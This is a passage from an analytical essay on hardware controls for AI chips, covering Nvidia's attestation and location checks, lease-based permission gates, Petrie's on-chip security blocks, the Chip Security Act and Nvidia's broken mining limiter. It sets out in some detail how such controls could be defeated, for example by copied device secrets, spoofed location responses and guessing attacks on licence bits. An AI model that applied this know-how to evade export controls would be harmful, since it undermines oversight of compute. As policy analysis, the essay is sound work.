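3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which checks them against Nvidia's reference values.
4. The service returns a pass or a fail, which the owner sees on a dashboard. The check runs every day, or whenever the owner requests it.

The agent can only read data and cannot change the server's configuration. Attestation works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Owners of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, get monitoring but not attestation.

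The service estimates a chip's location from server data and the travel time of messages, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Travel time limits distance because signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a message from a computer in Singapore within one millisecond, it is at most 100 km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. An owner can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner. Network detours and processing time make real estimates coarser. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, though perhaps not from the nearest datacenters in Malaysia.

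The timing shows only how far away the answering computer is. If a smuggler copies a GPU's root secret (break C), he can put the copy on an ordinary computer in Singapore and ship the GPU to Shanghai. The computer will answer promptly with valid signatures. Nvidia can revoke that GPU's certificate, but only after it learns that the secret was copied.

If the flaw is in updatable firmware (break A), Nvidia can release a fix and reject the old version at the next check. An owner may be able to make a GPU give false measurements if the flaw is in the boot ROM (break B), or if Nvidia's firmware signing key is stolen (break D) and the chip lacks DICE. In either case, inspectors would have to visit.

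In all four cases the chip keeps computing at full speed, so a bad report hurts only an owner who still needs something, such as permission to buy more GPUs.

Reports can also cover workloads. In *Part II* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a separate processor that monitors an AI accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the total computation in a training run. A sealed enclosure protects both. Britain's research agency ARIA commissioned the series, partly with treaties between rival countries in mind. For verification alone, Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could secretly alter many devices. Inspectors could still find opened devices after the electronic reports had become unreliable. But a firmware attack would leave the enclosure intact, so inspectors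 would find nothing.

### Chips that need permission

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a stronger control in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance datacenter AI chip would have a hardened security module that checks for valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. The module would block the chip if either check failed. CNAS says users would therefore have to install the fix when someone finds a flaw in the firmware.

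Suppose leases last 30 days and the vendor releases a fix on 1 March. From that day, the authoriser, which signs the leases, refuses to sign them for chips that still report the old firmware version. An owner who renewed on 28 February can run the old firmware until 30 March, and then has to update or stop. Under Intel's default reference data, the owner would have had a year to update, and an unpatched machine would still compute after that.

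Lease expiry can force an owner to patch a chip only if the chip can prove which version it runs, which TCB recovery makes possible, and the gate still works. The gate is the part of the chip that stops it when there is no lease. If a flaw lets the owner open the gate, the owner never needs another lease and has no reason to patch. A minor bug in the gate can therefore do more lasting damage to the control than a serious one elsewhere in the chip.

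A firmware gate is the quickest to deploy. Petrie earlier proposed one that uses security hardware already present in AI chips, and Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. A vendor can repair such a gate with an ordinary update, but the owner also has more ways to open it, such as exploiting a flaw in the firmware or boot ROM or using a stolen firmware signing key. Chips already sold are harder to control because their firmware has no gate, and a hostile owner can keep that firmware or try to roll back to it. For exports already planned, CNAS suggests using early versions of a firmware gate as an extra precaution, which would let the vendor install the gate before delivery.

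In Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the gate is in hardware, repeated thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, or security block, works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce. The chip sends it to the authoriser, probably through the owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
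4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it allows. At zero, it stops a function that the chip cannot do without, such as directing packets of data to the left or the right.

The chip stops when its allowance runs out, so nobody has to send it an "off" signal, which might never reach a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. The allowance counts operations instead of days, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with a clock. Switching the chip off and on again would remove a microcode update, but it resets the allowance to zero.

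The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one at about 1 in 10^25, assuming 36 trillion previous licences. His inputs (a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, two licences a day, five years) give only about 3.7 trillion licences, so a match is even less likely. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100's 80 billion transistors.

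These blocks contain no secret for break C to expose. But a nonce does not identify the chip that produced it, so an owner with 1,000 approved chips could submit nonces from 1,000 smuggled ones. The authoriser could sign only as many licences as the approved chips need. Each smuggled chip in use would then leave an approved one idle. To tell the chips apart, the authoriser would need signed requests, which would again require a device secret. Petrie leaves open how authorisers should decide whom to license.

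If each chip signs its lease requests with its own secret, the authoriser can respond to a leaked secret by refusing leases to that chip's identity. The chip then stops when its current lease runs out. This works only if each lease names its chip and the gate checks the name. Otherwise the owner could keep the chip running on leases obtained under another chip's stolen identity.

The most damaging theft for this kind of control is of the authoriser's private key, because the thief can then sign unlimited licences. Petrie's design wires the public key into the circuit so that nobody can change it, but this also means that nobody can replace it after a theft. Spare keys like Caliptra's would not solve this, because an owner who has the stolen key can write his own licences and never load an order to retire that key. Petrie proposes splitting the signing power among several parties and using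 different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft compromises only one batch. Each batch's key needs separate storage, or a single intrusion could take them all.

### Limits fixed in the hardware

A 2024 working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, discusses a limit called a fixed set, under which chips can exchange data at full speed only within a small group that never changes. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the limit affects such training much more than it affects smaller jobs. A simplified version could work as follows:

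1. At the factory, the manufacturer forms groups of 64 chips and burns into each chip's fuses a hash of the list of the group's public keys.
2. When two chips connect, each sends the other a random number and gets it back with a signature.
3. If the signature matches a key on the list, the link runs at full speed. Otherwise the link's circuitry slows it to a hundredth of that speed.

The owner needs no lease and no connection to the vendor, but can't replace a failed chip with one from outside the group. If a flaw in the circuitry allows fast links to any chip, the vendor can't correct it and has no lease to withhold, so the only remedy is to replace the chips.

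A simpler fixed limit caps the speed of every link and needs no keys. From late 2022, Nvidia sold a chip with such a limit in China, the A800. It exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600, which kept it under the American export limit of the time. In October 2023 the government dropped link speed from the rule and used measures of computing performance instead. The A800s already in China kept the old limit, and nobody could change it. Users can also adapt to a fixed limit without breaking it. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the A800's successor, which also had slower links.

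On the other hand, breaks A, C and D do not affect a cap set purely by wiring, because it has no firmware to exploit, no device secret to copy and no signing key to steal. These breaks can affect a cap that firmware applies after reading a fuse, because someone who can run their own firmware can ignore the fuse.

### What remains after each break

The table assumes a hostile owner. "Gate" again means whatever stops a chip that has no lease.

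| Break | Reporting | Permission | Fixed limit in circuitry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flaw in updatable code | Repair and proof if the owner updates. Otherwise verifiers exclude a chip that still computes | If the gate holds, expiry forces the repair. If the flaw opens the gate, replacement | Unaffected |
| B: flaw in boot ROM or fixed circuitry | No repair. Physical inspection or replacement | If the gate holds, the authoriser can stop the whole model. If the flaw is in the gate, replacement | Replacement, if the flaw is in the limit |
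| C: leaked device secret | Revocation once someone notices, or a new key delivered by hand | Refusing leases stops the chip. If the secret itself authorises use, replacement | Nothing to leak under a plain cap. With group keys, a device could pose as a member, and the remedy is replacement |
| D: leaked vendor signing key | New key if the chip has a spare and the owner installs the update | A stolen lease key frees every chip with the matching public key. Replacement | Unaffected |

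Permission controls have the strongest recovery in the table but also some of the worst outcomes. While the gate works, excluding a chip stops it, whereas under a reporting control, exclusion only makes verifiers distrust the chip. When the gate fails, the control no longer restricts the chip, and the only sign the authoriser sees may be that an owner has stopped asking for leases.

Stopping every chip of a model after a boot ROM flaw would also shut down the chips of honest owners, who may be the large majority. An authoriser would probably hesitate, as Intel did with its grace periods, or keep issuing leases to customers whose datacenters it could inspect.

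The "replacement" entries in the table apply only if someone has designed a better chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms could add adequate hardware security within 18 months to four years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for a further 2.7 to 3.9 years. Their estimate is for introducing controls for the first time, but replacing a broken control would presumably take about as long.

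Petrie and Aarne also consider components that manufacturers could add to existing accelerators, for instance by replacing the server's network card. A vendor could later replace a broken component and keep the expensive accelerator, just as pay-television companies replaced their cards. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find an added component easier to separate from the accelerator than a built-in one. An owner who has separated the two has no reason to accept a replacement component.

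### Whether many blocks prevent a shared flaw

Attackers usually have the advantage because they need only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything. Petrie's thousands of blocks are meant to reverse this by making the attacker defeat the blocks without damaging the functions they control. This is convincing against physical attacks. If disturbing the chip's voltage defeats a single block 99% of the time, and each block fails or holds independently, the chance of defeating 1,000 of them in one attempt is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. An attacker who edits the circuits with a beam of ions would need thousands of precise edits on every chip.

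A design mistake is different, because every copy of the block contains it. If one block accepts a malformed licence, every block on every chip does, so ten thousand copies are no safer than one. The attacker may not need to touch the hardware. EntrySign was a mistake of this kind.

Petrie proposes mixing different designs on each chip. Some blocks could use other signature algorithms, including ones intended to resist quantum computers. Others could avoid needing random numbers by combining a block identifier with a counter, which takes about 2,000 one-time-programmable bits for daily licences over five years. Symmetric blocks would share a 256-bit key with the authoriser instead of using public keys, but they would again contain secrets that an owner might extract.

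One variant uses no cryptography. The authoriser has a copy of 10,000 secret bits that the factory programmed into the block. Each licence must contain 50 of these bits, and the nonce determines which ones. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half, to an eavesdropper, who would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new licence. That would take roughly 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one per second.

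This estimate is rough. If the block draws a new nonce after every failure, some nonces will require fewer unknown bits, and the chance of success per attempt is (3/4)^50, or about 1 in 1.8 million. The attack would then take about 20 days. Random licences would overlap, however, so they would reveal closer to 3,900 bits, and by the same method the attack would take about two years. A hostile owner could bring this back towards 20 days by restarting the chip until the nonce required bits he had not yet seen. These blocks therefore get weaker as the chip ages, and the authoriser cannot give them new secrets.

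Mixing designs on the same chip helps. If a chip uses three designs, each with a 10% chance of an exploitable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three have one is 0.1%. The owner needs to defeat all three because each controls something the chip cannot work without. If the owner defeats one, the others may hold long enough for the vendor to change the chips it has not yet made.

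The flaws may not be independent, though, because the same engineers would probably design all the variants with the same software tools. Petrie suggests that several blocks might share the high-voltage source that writes their counters, and notes that an attacker might disable such a source. An old licence could then work again. The owner might also find a way to compute that avoids every gated function, which would defeat all the designs at once. Petrie recommends auditing the layout for such routes.

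Using more designs also raises the chance that a chip will refuse a valid licence. Suppose each design independently has a 10% chance of a fault that causes this. The chance that at least one of three has such a fault is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%, and one faulty design is enough to stop an honest owner's chip. Petrie thinks manufacturers can control this risk with the techniques they already use for other circuits.

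Petrie's countermeasures, such as dismantling a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes, all aim to prevent a break. They would not let a vendor repair the blocks after a break, because it could not correct the wiring of chips already sold.

### Who may update or stop the chips

A power to force updates or withhold leases is also valuable to an attacker. NVIDIA argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars use its GPUs, and a sudden stop in any of these could be dangerous. An attacker could steal the signing key, or do great damage just by keeping the authoriser's servers offline until the leases ran out. A government that controls the authoriser could threaten to stop a foreign customer's chips in an unrelated dispute.

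Nvidia can already sign new firmware for its GPUs, and nobody proposes to take that power away. At present the owner decides whether to install it. A lease weakens the owner's control over that decision, which is also why it can force a hostile owner to accept a repair. A designer can therefore reduce the risk but cannot remove it entirely without losing the ability to recover.

CNAS would use these mechanisms mainly on specialised datacenter chips, which keeps most consumer devices out of an attacker's reach. It also says they need no secret monitoring or insecure back doors. Petrie suggests leases of a few days, so that operators have time to restore a lost connection, with satellite links or physical delivery of storage devices as a fallback. Longer leases protect honest operators better from outages but give hostile owners more time to run vulnerable firmware.

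Both designs from 2025 would divide the signing power among several parties. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the authorisation keys. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the device would accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, had approved it. Different types of update could need different approvals, and an update could change the rules for accepting later ones.

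If there are n key holders and the device requires t signatures, a thief must steal t keys to sign anything, and someone who wants to prevent all signing must destroy or block n − t + 1 keys. With five holders and a threshold of three, both numbers are three. Raising the threshold to four makes theft harder, but losing two keys would then prevent any new lease, and the chips would stop. If the keys signed updates instead, the same loss would leave the chips running with their existing flaws. A low threshold for renewing leases and a high one for changing the rules may be sensible.

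Dividing the power to sign also makes it possible to recover from stolen keys. If a thief has one key out of five and the threshold is three, the other four holders can approve an update that removes the stolen key from the list. A hostile chip owner who buys that key and refuses the update still cannot approve anything alone. If the thief has three keys, he can rewrite the list himself. A flaw in the code that counts signatures could also let someone pass the check with none.

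Making the holders independent of each other may be harder than the cryptography. Five companies in one country may all have to obey the same court order. Holders from rival countries are less likely to abuse their power together, but they could deadlock over an urgent fix. Petrie and Aarne want the hardware and code to be open so that each side can look for back doors, but that would not settle a disagreement about whether to sign a fix.

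Where a treaty guarantee has to cover future use, Petrie and Aarne propose that the enclosure should also permanently disable the accelerator when it detects tampering, before an attacker can extract the keys. This would protect against an owner who no longer cares about being caught. A false alarm would destroy an honest owner's hardware, and they require false alarms to be rare.

### Law and products at the end of 2026

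As of early December 2026, no control required by American law or announced by Nvidia included a lease. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neocloud providers (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The aim is to help combat smuggling, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time and that Nvidia also planned physical inspections after delivery. Nvidia had disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse, and Voltgrid News found no start date.

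The requirement made an optional datacenter management tool a condition of doing business for some customers, but the tool's technical capabilities seem to be the same. Nvidia says in its May description that the daily check confirms that each GPU's configuration is untampered with and up to date. The check can therefore reveal a missing update, but the agent is read-only and cannot install it. The description includes no procedure for a GPU whose key someone has copied. Physical inspection would still be useful in that case because it does not depend on the chip's signature, provided that inspectors look for the GPU itself and do not accept a computer impersonating it.

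The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location checking for exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats his account from MIT Technology Review and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

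By November the Act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the Act in the final package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century.

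*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House in June, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, though the final version may differ. The mechanism can be software that measures location by the timing of messages, a regular inspection, or a statement by a trustworthy company that all its chips are accounted for. With either of the last two, exporters could comply without relying on the chip's root of trust. The amendment does not direct the department to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, so location software would probably run on the root of trust that the chips already have, and would fail with it.

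The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that even a mandatory location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the June text, which says only that it does not direct the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing. A company could still choose to build one. But the clause means the Act would not by itself create a lease, or any other way to make a chip stop when its owner refuses an update.

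The June text provides for mechanism failures. The department's final rule may require companies to report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, including any evidence of tampering, but it must first give them reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Within two years of enactment, and every year for three years after, the department must assess possible improvements, including how easily someone could defeat them and what it would cost to do so at scale.

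If the department finds a better mechanism, it has up to two more years to require it. The first improvements could therefore arrive four years after the Act becomes law. The requirement would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a chip that stayed with its foreign owner could keep the old mechanism, even after someone had broken it.

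## Whether one break frees existing AI chips for good

The Chip Security Act could leave defeated location mechanisms in use abroad. A more general argument says that any control built into AI chips would end the same way, because a single break frees every chip already sold. It has five premises:

1. The owner holds the chip and wants to free it from the control.
2. Nobody can repair the broken part without the owner's consent.
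3. An attacker can repeat the break cheaply on every chip of that model.
4. The owner needs nothing further from the vendor or a verifier.
5. The chips stay useful long enough to matter.

The conclusion is that one break permanently frees the existing stock.

Rohlf (2024) comes close to this argument in an essay on hardware controls. He expects patching to be harder than for ordinary software because the control is in an adversary's hands. He concludes that such a control must be nearly perfect to have long-term value. CNAS had cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave as an encouraging precedent, but Rohlf replies that anyone trying to evade export controls would spend far more than people spend on jailbreaking phones.

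If premises 1 to 4 are true of a chip, it stays free for the rest of its working life. Premise 5 determines how much that matters. All five were true, at least for a while, of a control that Nvidia put on its graphics cards.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that were already scarce. Mining consists of repeating a calculation called a hash as fast as possible. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that, from the launch of Nvidia's new GeForce RTX 3060 on 25 February, its driver software would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate by about half. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for miners, without display outputs.

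Nvidia told journalists that the mining limiter was "not just a driver thing", according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. The limiter relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS. Nvidia signed the driver and the BIOS, and signature checks were supposed to stop miners from installing altered versions.

The limiter failed within three weeks without an attack, because Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter's code. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that withdrawing the driver did not help because too many people already had copies. The driver had a genuine signature and no expiry date, so the cards would keep accepting it. Every earlier RTX 3060 driver had included the limiter, so miners had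 previously had no older version to go back to. The effect was much like that of a stolen signing key, although no key had leaked.

The damage was smaller than it could have been. The driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Other checks still worked, such as one that detected the narrow connection to the motherboard that is typical of mining machines. But Smith estimated that an unthrottled RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day. At that rate, a miner would recover the $329 list price in 66 days.

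Nvidia's repair covered only cards it had not yet shipped. It released driver 466.27 with an updated limiter and required it for products shipped from mid-May (NVIDIA, 2021). In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) guessed that Nvidia had blown a fuse or two in the new chips so that they would reject the old BIOS. The new BIOS would then reject the old drivers, and the new driver would apply the limit. Cards already in miners' machines could keep using driver 470.05.

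Later in May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", but not to the RTX 3090. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, attributes the omission to the card's $1,500 price, which made it less attractive to miners.

The revised limiter lasted longer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer* reported that in early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and threatened to publish software and firmware data about the limiter. On 7 May NiceHash, a mining software company, announced a program that removed the limit completely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). It is unclear whether the stolen data helped.

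By then, Nvidia had put a third version of the limiter in two newer cards, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080. NiceHash unlocked 90% of the cards' mining speed later the same month, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and a month later Nvidia removed the mining limiter from its drivers. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that in a test, an RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 million to 103 million hashes a second with the new driver. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) credits the fall in cryptocurrency prices and the end of Ethereum mining, rather than the limiter, with easing the shortage of cards.

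### How far the precedent carries over

Nvidia's limiter mostly supports the argument that one break frees existing chips for good. Even as the vendor, with fuses and signed firmware available, Nvidia could not update a card if its owner did not want the update. Once NiceHash had a working program, freeing another card took one download.

But the second version of the limiter went on sale in late May 2021 and wasn't fully unlocked until May 2022, so it resisted a complete bypass for about 11 of the 16 months until Ethereum mining ended. It was only partly effective during that time because, as PC Gamer notes, miners could use the rest of a card's capacity to mine a second currency. Even so, the limiter restricted mining for most of the period in which Nvidia needed it, although it eventually failed on every card.

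A designer of AI chip controls would have some advantages over Nvidia in 2021. Nvidia's mining limiter had no lease, so permission never expired for a leaked driver or an unlocked card. Nvidia was also only trying to keep miners away from cards meant for gamers, which probably did not justify expensive hardware changes.

Other differences favour the attacker. Ethereum mining is easy to recognise because it reads memory at random almost constantly, and Smith had not seen the limiter slow down anything else. A training run that a treaty forbids may perform the same operations as one that it allows, just more of them. A government could also spend far more on breaking a control than a mining software company could. The limiter is therefore good evidence about controls that are built into drivers and firmware and never expire. It is much weaker evidence about a hardware gate such as Petrie's,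 which has no driver to swap.

### Owners who do not want out

Most AI chips belong to companies with little reason to break the controls. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself, which would not carry American controls. An American cloud company that freed its chips from the controls would gain little and risk its contracts and export licences.

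This objection narrows the conclusion but doesn't refute it. A break frees the chips of owners who want them freed, and those are the owners the controls are meant to restrain. The number of freed chips can also grow as chips are resold. When NiceHash's program appeared, Lal (2022), in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3000 series LHR mining limit gets fully bypassed*, suggested that limited cards selling near list price might now be a good buy. A break in an AI chip would presumably also raise its resale price, and an honest company replacing old servers may not know who the final buyer is. If the company had installed the fix and a fuse prevented rollback, the buyer would get a repaired chip. CNAS says on-chip controls would need a way to track who owns each datacenter chip, and resale is one reason.

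The objection is even weaker under a treaty between rival states. Governments could want their own companies to escape the limits, so an American cloud company might be as hostile an owner as a Chinese one.

### Leases that expire before a break spreads

A lease can force an update if the gate still works. Some breaks open the gate, but an attacker may need time to apply them to each chip. If the leases on the chips the attacker hasn't reached run out first, most existing chips might seem safe.

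Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips and can free 200 a day. The vendor hears of the break on day 10 and releases a fix on day 20. Leases last a week, so the last lease on the old firmware expires on day 27. By then the owner has freed 5,400 chips, and the other 4,600 have to update or stop working.

The owner can let the chips stop. A chip without a lease still has the old firmware and its flaw, so he can keep freeing 200 a day and finish on day 50. Because of the expiry, he loses at most 23 days' use of some chips. The expiry would have protected the 4,600 only if the break worked solely on a chip with a current lease, for instance because the flawed code ran only after the chip had accepted one.

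Leases work better when the vendor finds the flaw first, as Google and Intel did with most of the TDX flaws. The owner then has to decide whether to install an update without knowing how serious the old flaw is. If he installs it, a version counter in the fuses can stop him from returning to the old firmware when the flaw becomes public. He could keep some chips switched off in the hope that somebody will find a way to free them, but he can't use those chips while he waits. Most hostile owners would probably update most of their chips, though they might compare the old and new firmware to find the flaw and use it on the few they had held back.

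Neither case helps if the flaw is in the boot ROM or the gate's wiring, because nobody can repair it, even with the owner's consent.

### Breaks that need laboratory work on each chip

"One break" can mean one discovery that works everywhere or one chip opened in a laboratory, and Rohlf considers this difference essential. A memory error shared by every copy of a control is cheap to exploit once somebody has found it. If the owner instead has to extract a different key from each chip with custom hardware, the cost rises with the number of chips. Rohlf thinks a useful control has to impose at least that per-chip cost.

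Freeing N chips costs F + cN, where F is the fixed cost of research and c is the cost per chip. The table assumes that F is $20 million.

| Work on each chip | Cost per chip for 10,000 chips | Cost per chip for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software only, $0 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Simple equipment, $5,000 | $7,000 | $5,200 |
| Advanced laboratory, $50,000 | $52,000 | $50,200 |

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI, so an owner would pay the amounts in the first two rows. At $50,000 a chip, the owner would instead look for compute without the control, such as older chips, Chinese chips or rented servers abroad. Rohlf warns that if any sufficiently powerful GPU lacks the control, an adversary will buy that one.

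Petrie designed his security blocks to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main opponent he considers is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, which could spend up to $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. The cost might not stop such a project, but the limited rate at which a laboratory can process chips could. If one workstation needs a day for each chip, ten workstations would take 1,000 days to free 10,000 chips, and the last chip would be nearly three years older by then.

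This is possibly the best objection to the whole argument, but it depends on the attack staying expensive. TEE.fail describes a memory probe built for a small fraction of the cost that earlier work had estimated. A laboratory attack on one chip can also reveal something that all the chips share, such as a wrapping key or a design mistake. Petrie recommends making any stored secret unique so that scanning one block does not unlock many others. That rules out a shared key, but not a shared design mistake.

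Defending individual chips against a state is also an unsolved problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers. It lists tamper resistance against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the open challenges.

### Drivers, spare parts and customers

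Chip owners normally keep dealing with the vendor, because they install new drivers, replace failed parts and may rent the chips to customers who ask for attestations. A vendor could make a break less worthwhile by refusing to serve the owners of freed chips.

Drivers are probably the weakest of these ties. Miners ran one program for months and didn't need the improvements in each new release. When they needed a newer driver, they could get it, because Nvidia offered the same download to everyone. NiceHash's second unlocking program required driver 512.15 or higher, so it worked with Nvidia's own updates. AI software changes faster than mining software, and new models may run poorly on an old driver. But a driver that runs today's models will still run them in three years, and a large owner could employ engineers to adapt later models to it.

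A lack of spare parts matters more, but its effect is slow. If 5% of the chips fail each year and the owner can't replace any, 86% will still work after three years. The owner can also reuse memory, power supplies and network cards from servers that fail.

A cloud company whose clients check attestations would lose business if its chips could no longer pass those checks, but a laboratory that uses its chips to train its own models would not.

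A hostile owner's next purchase is probably his strongest remaining tie to the vendor. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so an owner denied new chips as punishment for freeing his old ones would soon have an outdated fleet. This threat could deter a company that buys legally every year, but it would not affect a buyer who depends on smugglers, because the vendor already refuses to sell to him.

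### Inspecting datacenters

An outside authority can also look for freed chips without relying on what the chips report. CNAS divides the settings for on-chip controls into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial ones. A covertly adversarial owner wants to use the chips freely without being noticed, so even rare inspections put the owner at risk. For such settings, CNAS suggests chips that show permanent signs of tampering, combined with occasional physical inspections.

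Large collections of chips are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that installed AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed more than 10 gigawatts. At roughly 670 watts per H100 equivalent, 100,000 of them would draw about 67 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database compiled without inspection powers, already covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites in September 2026.

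A smaller collection is easier to miss. Ten thousand chips, the scale that worries Petrie, would draw about 7 megawatts by the same estimate, and an owner could divide them among several buildings. Inspectors also need permission to enter, which an openly adversarial government can refuse. A refusal shows that something is probably wrong, but it doesn't stop the chips from running.

Inspection therefore changes what the owner risks but does not repair the chip. It deters owners who still have something to lose, such as export licences or a treaty partner's compliance.

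### Ageing chips in a growing fleet

Even a freed chip wears out, and newer chips soon surround it. The following example shows how quickly a generation of broken chips can lose its importance. It assumes that:

- the broken generation holds half of all AI compute on the day of the break
- the vendor sells no more of the broken chips after that day
- total AI compute grows 2.3 times a year
- a fifth of the remaining broken chips retire each year.

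The share after t years is then

share = 0.5 × (0.8 ÷ 2.3)^t

This gives 17% after one year, 6% after two and 2% after three. Over the same three years, the number of broken chips falls only to 51% (0.8³) of the original stock.

The growth rate comes from an Epoch AI estimate for Nvidia chips since 2019. Half of all compute is a large but plausible share for one generation, since in the same estimate the Hopper generation at one point accounted for 77% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips.

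More recent estimates of growth are higher. Epoch AI found that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that capacity rose 2.6-fold in the latest year, as mentioned above. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023, so the stock should keep growing at roughly this pace unless sales growth slows further.

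Nobody seems to have published a measured retirement rate for AI chips. The nearest figure, also from Epoch AI, is that older generations tend to fall below half of cumulative compute about four years after their introduction. That reflects new sales diluting the share of old chips, not old chips being switched off. A retirement rate of 20% a year implies an average remaining life of five years. Because the actual rate is uncertain, the table uses rates on either side of 20%.

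| Yearly growth of total compute | Yearly retirement | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Broken chips still running after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 20% | 17% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 51% |
| 2.6 times | 20% | 15% | 4.7% | 1.5% | 51% |
| 2.6 times | 10% | 17% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 73% |
| 2.6 times | 30% | 13% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 34% |
| 1.5 times | 20% | 27% | 14% | 7.6% | 51% |

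The 10% row may be the most realistic one for hostile owners. New chips do more work with the same electricity, which gives a company that can buy them a reason to retire its old ones. An owner who cannot buy new chips will keep the old ones running as long as possible.

The assumption that the vendor stops selling broken chips at once is optimistic, because redesigning them could take years. If the broken generation still makes up half of all compute for one more year, its share starts to fall a year later. With compute growing 2.6 times a year and 20% of chips retired annually, the share is 50% after one year, 15% after two and 4.7% after three. The number of broken chips in use also grows 2.6 times during the extra year of sales, so the delay adds more broken chips than a year of retirement removes.

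### When share matters and when capacity does

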